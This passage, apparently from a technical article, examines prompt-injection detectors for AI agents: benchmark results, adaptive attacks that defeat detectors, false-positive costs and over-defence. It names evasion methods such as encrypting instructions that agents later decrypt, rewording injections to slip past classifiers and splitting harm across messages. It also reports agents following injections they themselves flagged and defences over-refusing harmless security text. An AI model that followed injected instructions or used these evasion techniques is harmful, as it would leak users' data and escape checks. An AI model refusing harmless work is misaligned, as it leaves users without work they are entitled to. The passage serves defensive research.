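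Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong label. It equals ln(1 + e^(−f)) for a page that should be flagged and ln(1 + e^f) for one that should pass. Softplus(u) = ln(1 + e^u) is near zero when u is very negative and grows steadily when u is positive, so the last term penalises the classifier unless the attacked page scores clearly higher than its clean copy. For text, the margin m is 0.5 and the weight λ is 0.75.

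Suppose the attacked page has a logit of 2 and the clean page a logit of 1. The classifier ranks the pages correctly, but with a threshold of 0 it would flag both. The two BCE penalties are 0.13 and 1.31, which average 0.72. The pair term adds 0.75 × Softplus(−0.5) = 0.36, for a total loss of 1.08. If training lowers the clean page's logit to −2, the total falls to 0.15.

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) terms are necessary because a deployed detector receives one page at a time, with no clean copy to compare it with. The pair term focuses training on the differences between the clean and injected copies of a page.

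The text classifier is trained on excerpts around injections and the matching excerpts from the clean pages. In use, the location of any injection is unknown, so the classifier scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest as the page's score, which means one suspicious window is enough to flag the page.

### How the detectors compared

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with 16 other models, nearly all general-purpose models acting as judges. Each received one view of a page and a written detection policy, but not the user's task. The table gives F1 as a percentage, followed by the false-positive rate, for some of the models:

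| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 / 20.99% | 88.96 / 21.21% | 89.67 / 19.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 / 25.32% | 89.54 / 20.98% | 87.44 / 27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |

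F1 alone is a poor guide for choosing a judge. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 on F1 in every view, but it flags roughly three to four times as many harmless pages. The published figures imply a recall of 96–97% for Astra and roughly 77–80% for Opus 5.5. A company that holds flagged messages for a person to review might prefer Opus 5.5, while one for which missing an attack would be unacceptable might prefer Astra.

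BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, while the frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61, about 100 to 1,000 times as much. BrowseSafe-Guard's lead narrows considerably outside HTML. A stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate on Markdown from 7.40% to 0.88% but lowered F1 from 93.26 to 90.58.

A detector can flag an injection in one view and miss it in another, even though every view contains it. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. Using all three would triple the number of checks and presumably add false alarms. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 of 93.32 with a 6.08% false-positive rate. The best of the four general-purpose models tested on screenshots reached an F1 of 78.70, but the strongest models were not among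 the four.

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage over the other models. Perplexity helped build both the benchmark and the winning detector, and the detector was trained on pairs from the same collection as the test pairs, while the other models received only a written policy. The result shows that a small model with the right training data can beat a far larger one without it, but not that BrowseSafe-Guard would win on another company's data. Training on injections found before a certain date and testing on later ones would be harder, and the benchmark includes the dates needed to do this.

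The way the team built the benchmark may also flatter detectors:

- Every live injection had already triggered a classifier or a text pattern and then convinced a majority of the model votes. Injections that nobody noticed are missing, so recall on the open web could be lower.
- The rewriting changed the page but not the injection. A trained classifier could partly learn to spot a passage in a different style from the model-written text around it.
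- In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, which is another clue that an attacker could easily remove.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Fifteen of the general-purpose models also had to carry out the user's task on the attacked pages, with simulated tools for actions such as sending email. GPT-5.4 judged whether each model had followed the injection. Chen and colleagues compared each result with that model's own verdict on the same page in the separate detection test.

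The models followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

The test counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, including partial or failed attempts, so these are not rates of successful attacks. Still, the models often failed to use an ability they had, which supports running a separate check even when the checker is the same model as the agent. Such a check would still have missed the other 26% of cases. The pooled figure also gives more weight to models that often follow injections.

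### Screening against an attacker who tries again

Finally, the team tested BrowseSafe-Guard as a screen in front of an agent that ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked. The attacking software first ran the agent with an original injection. If the attack failed, other models examined the agent's response and rewrote the injection. The software made up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

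| | No screening | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but most attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise them. Of the 862 successful attacks on the screened agent, 848 used a page that the detector had passed. For goals that required a change outside the agent's answer, such as altering a file or emailing out a customer list, screening cut the attack success rate from 82.13% to 66.67%.

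The attacking software had unusually good feedback, because it could reset the same agent and learn which parts of its goal it had not yet achieved. Whoever planted the lamp note probably can't watch the purchasing agent, but could practise on a copy that uses a similar model and detector.

The lamp quote also differs from everything in this benchmark, which contains web pages but no messages between agents. The product note came from a web page, so its wording may resemble the training examples. But the supplier's agent may have shortened or reworded it, and the quote lacks the menus, buttons and comments that surround an injection on a page. The false-positive rate could differ too, because suppliers' messages contain many legitimate requests, such as "please confirm the delivery address by Friday".

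## Why detectors miss injections

When an attack got past BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector had nearly always classified the page as clean. A detector could miss the lamp note for several reasons, each with its own remedy. The detector may be unable to read the note, or the note may look like ordinary business. The harm may depend on other messages that the detector judges separately. The detector may reach its verdict too late, or the note may influence the model that judges it.

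### Text that becomes readable later

A detector evaluates text as it is when scanned, but an agent with tools can transform the text afterwards, for instance by opening an archive or running a program that produces new text. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (August 2026), researchers at Adversa AI got encrypted instructions past the guardrails of both chatbots, which then decrypted them with their own code-running tools.

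As with parser disagreement, the detector and the model end up with different text. Here the message contains no readable instruction when it arrives, so the detector misses the injection even though it reads the message correctly. Normalising the text first helps only if the gateway can undo the transformation, which for an encrypted message requires the key.

The readable version of a compressed or encrypted message usually reaches the model as the result of another tool call. A detector at the tool-result boundary can therefore scan it then, as long as it also scans the output of the agent's own local tools, which developers might exempt because they wrote them. A gateway can't scan the readable version if the message is decompressed or decrypted on the agent's machine. The company could hold every message that the detector can't read, but that would also hold up legitimate compressed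 catalogues and encrypted contracts from suppliers.

### Requests that look like ordinary business

Other injections are readable from the start but don't look like attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes many that got past detectors and contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. One resembled a note about company policy. Without more context, a detector that flags such notes will also flag many genuine ones.

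He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, explain the problem more formally. Let o be the text that a tool returns and φ(o) the features that the detector uses, such as word choice or sentence structure. If B is the set of feature values that the detector treats as an attack, its verdict is:

δ(o) = 1 if φ(o) is in B, and 0 otherwise

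If an injection d works on the agent but triggers the detector, the attacker can search for a rewording d′ that has the same effect on the agent, with φ(d′) outside B. The attacker controls the wording, and the formula doesn't include the user's request. In the lamp example, the note could demand the customer list or mention in passing that the supplier needs it, and the agent might send the list in either case.

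He et al. prefer to check whether the agent's next tool call follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't rewrite. Claude Code's classifier similarly compares planned calls with the user's messages.

This check still requires judgement about what a task needs. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that their strongest attacking model was better than weaker ones at making an unrelated tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. A lamp supplier clearly doesn't need a customer list, but it's harder to tell whether it needs the name and mobile number of someone at the warehouse.

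### Harm spread over several messages

Some attacks contain no single message that a detector should flag. In an example that Kurakin and colleagues cite from earlier work, listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative tasks, but together they can amount to ransomware.

A detector that scores messages one at a time can miss an injection when the harm depends on the whole sequence. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message doesn't solve this, because the same messages also occur in harmless sequences. For example, one message might ask the purchasing agent to save the customer list in a project folder, and another, a week later, might ask it to share that folder with the supplier. Companies have good reasons to make either request, but together the two would give the supplier the customer list.

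To catch this, the detector needs a record of earlier messages and actions, possibly from several agents, since one agent's history didn't help ORBIT's guardian agent catch a security flaw split between two agents. But a longer record takes more compute to process and contains more text that an attacker may have written.

There is less evidence for this kind of failure than for disguised requests. Kurakin and colleagues' tests end after one unrelated tool call, so they show that an attacker can cause one such call, but not that the attacker can combine several into a harmful sequence.

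### A verdict that arrives too late

A detector can also recognise an injection but fail to prevent the harm. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported that the agent Manus warned its user about malicious code in an email only after running it. Manus no longer has this flaw.

A detector may reach its verdict after the agent has already acted if it runs alongside the agent to save time, or if it examines only the agent's final answer. How much this matters depends on whether the action can be undone. The lamp company can cancel an order within the hour, but it can't take back a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

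Recall doesn't reveal this failure, because it counts an injection as detected even when the detector flags it too late. A buyer who compared detectors by recall alone would rate a late detector as highly as one that flags injections in time. The remedy is to hold irreversible actions until the detector finishes its check, which delays harmless ones too.

### A judge that the text can influence

A message can sway the model that inspects it by claiming that somebody has already approved it. Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers can also search for inputs that fool automated judges of harmful content, because these judges are themselves machine-learning models. This applies to small classifiers and to language models that write out their reasoning.

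Known-answer tests, which check whether the text distracts a test model, can fail too. DataSentinel, one such test, did much worse than in its developers' tests when Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against it. The attacking model had to get past the test and make the main model do a different task, such as checking messages for spam when the user had asked whether their tone was positive or negative. DataSentinel missed the injection every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. In the published example, the injected text redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

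MELON, another defence based on behaviour, runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to something in the tool results. Nasr and colleagues searched automatically for injections that took effect only in the real run. Their attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking software had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had full details.

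### Why fixed tests overstate protection

The developers of many of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. They usually tested on a fixed set of attacks that somebody had written before the defence existed. With one prepared injection dᵢ for each of n tasks, such a test measures:

fixed success = (1/n) Σᵢ s(dᵢ, i)

Here s is 1 if the attack on task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. A real attacker can try a whole set of injections Dᵢ on a task and needs only one of them to work:

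adaptive success = (1/n) Σᵢ max over d in Dᵢ of s(d, i)

If Dᵢ includes the prepared injection, the second figure can't be lower than the first. Repetition alone gives an attack that works 1% of the time a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

An attacker who learns from failed attempts succeeds even more often. Attacks against BrowseSafe-Guard succeeded on 84.18% of tasks within 64 attempts. If the later attempts had been no better than the first, they would have succeeded on at most 59%.

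Fixed tests overstate a detector's performance even more if it was trained on the same kinds of attack. In most uses of machine learning, a model that handles only familiar cases still has some value. Nasr and colleagues argue that security is different, because attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar cases.

**Simple filters and weak benchmarks.** Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) asked in *Indirect Prompt Injections* whether benchmarks had become so easy that a very simple defence could pass them. Their Sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's task and a tool result, then rewrites the result without any suspected injection before the agent reads it. It needs no special training, and they used the same prompt for every benchmark.

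The Sanitizer reduced attack success against a GPT-4o agent from 57.69% to zero on AgentDojo, a popular benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. It also reduced attack success from 56.09% to zero on a version of τ-bench's customer-service tasks with data-stealing attacks added.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't conclude that the problem was solved. They examined the benchmarks and found several faults:

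- In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed even if it ignored the injection. Some scoring rules were also too strict. Corrections raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%.
- Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely from all the tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.
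- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defence that blocked every tool result would get a perfect score.

Some of these faults make detectors look good, but the one in Agent Security Bench mainly exaggerates the danger to an undefended agent. A more serious problem for judging detectors is that the attacks are conspicuous, and many use fixed formats or special tags that a language model can easily recognise.

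To test this, the researchers attacked AgentDojo's messaging tasks in three stages and moved on only when the earlier stages had failed. They began with an existing attack, then disguised the injection as trustworthy background information, and finally let a language model with knowledge of the defence revise it ten times. They compared the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injected passages and then deletes them. The table gives the share of attacks that had succeeded by the end of each stage:

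| Defence | Existing attack | Disguised injection | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mostly at the second stage, before the attacker had adapted to it. The Sanitizer's recall of 99.53% on AgentDojo's own attacks gave little reason to expect the 30% in the last column. The Sanitizer's developers designed the stages and stopped after ten revisions, so a longer search by someone else might succeed more often.

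### When the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in October 2025. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add reminders or markers that help the model keep to its task.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters place a detector before or after the model.
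- Secret-knowledge defences, such as DataSentinel and MELON, rely on information that the attacker is supposed to lack.

Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest are meant to stop prompt injection. Each automated attack repeatedly generates inputs, scores the results and uses the promising inputs to generate better ones. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

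Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human competitors found 123 successful injections even under the strictest filter setting. On a selection of scenarios that both groups attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

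The other defences did no better. Attack success against two prompting defences rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a training defence, it rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers concluded that detectors are easy to install and can stop some unsophisticated attacks, so they are useful but limited.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models and detectors date from 2025 or earlier. They also come from tests that strongly favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the 71% figure against PIGuard doesn't prove that PIGuard was the best filter.

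He and colleagues repeated the exercise in June 2026, testing six adaptive attacks against seven defences on agents built with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacking software had access to the agent's actions but not to the models' internal values. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

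The table shows attack success on Qwen3-4B for the defences that inspect incoming text or its effects:

| Defence | Worst fixed attack | Worst adaptive attack | Average of six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 20.8% |

The rise from 21.7% to 41.8% partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers ran the two kinds of attack on different cases. They ran fixed attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take much longer, so they ran those on only 40, chosen because a simpler attack had already succeeded against the undefended agent. Even the undefended agent's worst case rose by 11 points.

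It is fairer to compare the defences with no defence on the same cases. By that measure, the average defence reduced the worst-case success rate by 53% with fixed attacks and by 27%, about half as much, with adaptive ones.

PIGuard lost more than that. Against fixed attacks, it looked like one of the best defences. Averaged over the adaptive attacks, the agent did slightly worse with PIGuard than with no defence, but the difference was only 4 of 240 runs and could easily be chance.

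Developers could respond by adding the new attacks to the training data. When He and colleagues tried this, they trained the agent's own model, not a separate detector, on attacks from an automated attacker. The attacker kept reusing whatever worked, and its output converged on two templates. Training on them increased the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. A detector trained on such a narrow collection would probably have the same problem.

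Their own defence, RETA, therefore rewards the attacking model for varied attacks and trains the agent to check each tool call against the user's task. On average, the six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time against the Qwen agent and 3.75% against the Llama agent. These are good results, but outside researchers haven't yet tested RETA the way Nasr and colleagues tested earlier defences, and several of the defences they broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

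### Stronger attacking models

By late 2026, the older tests had become easy for the best agents. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that attacks carried over from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In their November 2026 study, they asked whether this meant that frontier models had solved prompt injection.

In each of the 100 test scenarios, the attacker's goal is a tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record somebody's health data. Most of the goals are deliberately harmless. A model might refuse an obviously harmful action because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise obey a stranger's instruction.

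The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, and each team starts with a different strategy. The agents test injections on the target model, post notes on a shared board and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent gets at most 20 attempts per scenario, so the swarm gets at most 320.

The researchers measure resistance after k attempts:

ARR@k = (scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeds) / (all scenarios)

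ARR stands for attack resistance rate, and a higher value is better for the defender. The table shows ARR@150 for three of the seven target models and the average of all seven, with attacking models of increasing general ability:

| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
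| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Average of seven | 42.1% | 42.1% | 38.7% | 23.1% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared invulnerable until the attacker was a copy of itself, which reduced its resistance to 66% when given all 320 attempts. A perfect score against one attacker can therefore be due more to the attacker's weakness than to the target's resistance.

The three Flash attackers achieved similar results, and most of the drop in resistance came with Gemini 4 Argon, so resistance didn't fall steadily as the attackers improved. The claim that stronger models make stronger attackers is plausible, but it depends heavily on one model.

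The table shows how well each model resists injections that reach it. The study doesn't measure detectors, and the researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other outside defences for the Gemini models in this comparison. The model's own resistance still matters to a company with a detector, because some injections will reach the model when the detector misses them. The same kind of swarm could presumably also search for text that fools a detector.

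A smaller test did include Google's outside defences. With GLM-5.3 as the attacking model and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target, the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. Without those defences, GLM-5.3 had beaten the same target in almost 90% of the new scenarios within 150 attempts. The defences may not explain all of the difference, because the attacker also had fewer attempts in the AgentDojo test and was given openly malicious goals that the model itself might refuse.

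### The case for an imperfect filter

None of this means that a company should do without a detector. Defenders of filters can argue as follows:

1. Most injections in circulation are the work of unskilled attackers who don't adapt them to a particular target.
2. Detectors catch most injections of that kind.
3. A skilled attacker has to make more attempts to get past a detector, and each failure may alert the company.
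4. So a detector reduces the number of successful attacks, even though a determined attacker can beat it.

Evidence from the public web supports the first premise. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google found many of the injections there harmless and the malicious ones relatively unsophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Google's count of malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

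Google looked at the public web because it is easy to observe. A web scan would miss an injection in an email or document that someone sent directly to a company to get its customer list.

Detector developers, at least, have good evidence for the second premise. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked most injections that the attacker had not yet revised, and the Sanitizer stopped the whole first stage of the attack on AgentDojo's messaging tasks.

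The third premise is harder to assess because few studies measure the attacker's cost directly. A rough calculation helps. If each attempt succeeds with probability p when there is no detector, and the detector catches a share r of the attempts that would have worked, the attacker needs on average this many independent attempts:

1 / (p(1 − r))

If a detector blocks 90% of injections, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts as without it. This is a minor obstacle for software that can run thousands of attempts on a private copy. It matters much more to someone who has to send each attempt to the real company, where an alert employee may start investigating after the third blocked quote.

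Some experiments do show that detectors increase the effort an attack takes. More than half of the successful attacks on the Sanitizer required the adaptive stage, whereas disguise alone was usually enough against PromptArmor. Yet PIGuard's average against adaptive attacks shows no extra effort within the number of attempts that He and colleagues allowed. The third premise is therefore true of only some detectors, and a company can't tell from the results of a fixed test which kind it has.

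An attacker may also need to discover a successful strategy only once. In one experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash and gave the swarm no strategies to start with. The target's ARR@150 was 35% when the swarm began every scenario afresh, but 5% when the software saved each successful strategy for later scenarios. If attackers share what they learn in the same way, a detector will protect the first systems attacked better than later ones, unless its developers find and block new strategies just as quickly.

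## False positives and what they cost

A detector that stops unskilled attackers may still not be worth using if it also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Injections are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so a detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an attack.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that N messages pass through a gateway. Let p be the base rate, R the detector's recall and F its false-positive rate. Then:

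- pN messages contain an injection, and the detector flags pRN of them.
- (1 − p)N messages are harmless, and the detector flags (1 − p)FN of them.

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Assume that the lamp company's agents receive a million messages and that 1 in 1,000 contains an injection. With the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured on HTML pages, the results would be:

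| | BrowseSafe-Guard | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 96.5% |
| False-positive rate | 1.35% | 14.3% |
| Injections caught | 980 | 965 |
| False alarms | about 13,490 | about 142,860 |
| Precision | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The two detectors catch almost the same number of attacks, but Astra raises more than ten times as many false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds that a message contains an injection by R/F, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 73 for BrowseSafe-Guard and 7 for Astra. If only one message in 1,000 contains an injection, a message flagged by either detector is still unlikely to contain one. On the benchmark, where half the pages contain an injection, the same rates give precisions of 98.6% and 87.1%.

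Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative when attacks are rare. A program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.9% of the million messages. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a similar problem in data from a public contest to attack an email assistant. Only 0.337% of submissions in the second phase fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would be right 99.7% of the time.

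### What the base rate might be

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. At 1 in 100, BrowseSafe-Guard's precision would be 42% and Astra's 6%. At 1 in 10,000, they would be 0.7% and 0.07%.

Some published figures can be mistaken for base rates. The 0.337% in the email contest is a success rate among submissions that were all attacks. Chen and colleagues confirmed injections on 5.3% of the pages they examined, but a classifier or a text pattern had already marked those pages as suspicious. A base rate would also count the unmarked pages.

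The data allows a rough estimate of precision in a deployed product. Perplexity's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages that its browser agent read. The panel of models later confirmed injections in 58,036 pages from the whole collection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, and every duplicate that the team removed was one of its flags, at most about 11% of its flags would have been correct. This isn't a firm limit, because the panel may have missed some injections or used a narrower definition than the classifier. But it suggests that the low precision in the worked example is realistic.

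### False alarms along a chain

A task that involves several messages can fail because of a false alarm on any one of them. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n harmless messages is:

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

The text classifier that Paul and Nandy put between their agents had a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and their example workflow contained 15 messages. If errors are independent, the classifier would wrongly flag at least one message in about 29% of clean workflows of that length (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

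False alarms may not be independent, though. When one agent forwards a quote to another, the detector checks mostly the same text again and will probably repeat any mistake. Some kinds of work also produce more suspicious-looking text than others. The share of workflows affected could range from 2.3%, if all the false alarms fell on the same few workflows, to 34.5%, if no workflow had more than one.

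Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, provides data for checking the assumption. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without running a language model or adding any attacks, so every output was harmless. AgentDojo supplied 339 outputs from 97 tasks, an average of 3.5 per task. Liu then ran fifteen detectors on these outputs and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The middle column below applies the formula with n = 3.5:

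| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked if independent | Tasks actually blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |

For all four detectors, the formula overestimates how many tasks false alarms block. Part of the error comes from using an average task length, since tasks differ in length. But Prompt Guard 1 blocked fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard even though it flagged the most outputs, so its false alarms must have been more concentrated in certain tasks.

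When false alarms are concentrated, they affect fewer tasks, but those same tasks may fail every time. A trained classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so rerunning a blocked task won't help unless the wording changes.

### Over-defence

Suppose the lamp supplier writes, "Please ignore our previous quote and use the new prices." This is an ordinary correction, but "ignore" and "previous" are also common in injections. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) use "over-defence" for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain such trigger words. They built a test set, NotInject, to measure over-defence and a detector meant to avoid it. They renamed the detector PIGuard when they published the work at a conference in 2025.

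They made NotInject in three steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless requests. A word became a candidate if it ranked much higher among the injections.
2. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers reviewed all 339.

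Four open-source detectors, including Meta's original PromptGuard and ProtectAI v2, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless sentences in NotInject. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3 did much better on NotInject but were mediocre at catching real attacks. A detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score on NotInject, so Li and Liu also tested every detector on attacks and on ordinary harmless text.

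Li and Liu's remedy is to find the trigger words that a detector has learned. After training, they gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of these tokens, and Li and Liu added the sentences to the training data. The resulting detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject, which they report as 30.8% better than the best open-source alternative.

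The remedy doesn't use NotInject, but the same model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences in much the same way, so the improvement might not carry over to text that people write.

Shire and Kim (2026) found this problem with a similar remedy in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained their own detectors and tested them on two groups of harmless prompts that resemble attacks: 600 written for the benchmark and 872 security-related prompts from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test still flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the 600 benchmark prompts, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so these results don't show how often a detector would flag harmless messages in normal traffic.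 They also didn't test whether training on examples closer to the public prompts would work better.

Later detectors have done better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for two general safety classifiers, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate rose from zero with one trigger word to 3.54% with three, and Granite's rose from 1.77% to 10.62%. These models are meant to detect harmful content in general, so passing NotInject doesn't show that they would catch the lamp note.

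Over-defence can also occur in rule-based detection, which involves no training. Munirathinam's near-matching method allowed synonyms so loosely that it flagged requests such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration". The wording was close enough to an attempt to extract a model's hidden instructions to trigger a match.

### False alarms without trigger words

Li and Liu's remedy also doesn't help when something other than a word causes the false alarm. In one of Liu's tests, a banking tool returned `{'message': 'Password updated.'}`. PIGuard scored this text 1.00, the highest possible, although it contains no instruction.

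The format of tool outputs seems to cause many of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall hardly changed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for a text's source. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when the label was "other", but only 4.4% when the label correctly identified them as tool results.

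A buyer can't estimate a detector's false alarm rate on tool results from its rate on prose. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Detectors with many false alarms on one of these agent benchmarks tended to have many on the other, so testing on someone else's tool results is still informative.

Some detectors raised few false alarms. Horizon-Labs raised none on the 339 AgentDojo outputs and flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 from τ-bench. But no false alarms on 339 examples is weak evidence of a very low false-positive rate. If a detector raises no alarms on n independent harmless examples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.9% here. If 1 in every 1,000 messages contained an injection, a 0.9% rate would limit precision to about 10%, even with perfect recall. For half the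 flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.1%, which takes thousands of harmless examples to confirm.

### Which legitimate messages suffer most

The evidence is strongest for text about security. Besides Shire and Kim's results, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a large effect in models trained to resist injections. One such defence, SecAlign, wrongly refused 3.3–6.7% of harmless texts with trigger words in ordinary contexts, but 45–65% of those that also used security terms. Another, StruQ, refused about 70% of both kinds, including an explanation of how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing two versions of a file. The test had only 61 samples and measured refusals by the agent's own model rather than flags from a separate detector. Still, a company whose agents handle vulnerability reports should expect more false alarms than one whose agents make routine purchases.

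Legal text may be another source of false positives. One of Shire and Kim's detectors, a simple word-counting model, flagged 25.2% of harmless legal prompts, possibly because contracts contain many commands and prohibitions.

Delegated tasks should also be prone to false alarms, because one agent is deliberately instructing another. Direct measurements are scarce. The closest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who found that helpful instructions in tool results could make DataSentinel raise false alarms.

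There is even less evidence for languages other than English. PIDS-Bench contains only English. NotInject includes some Chinese and Russian, but its standard breakdown is by number of trigger words, not by language. Many of the attacks in the BrowseSafe++ training data are English injections on pages in another language. A detector trained on these pages might learn to flag any English passage on a foreign-language page, such as an English product description in an Italian lamp catalogue. Chen and colleagues didn't report false-positive rates by language, so this remains a guess.

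### What a false alarm costs

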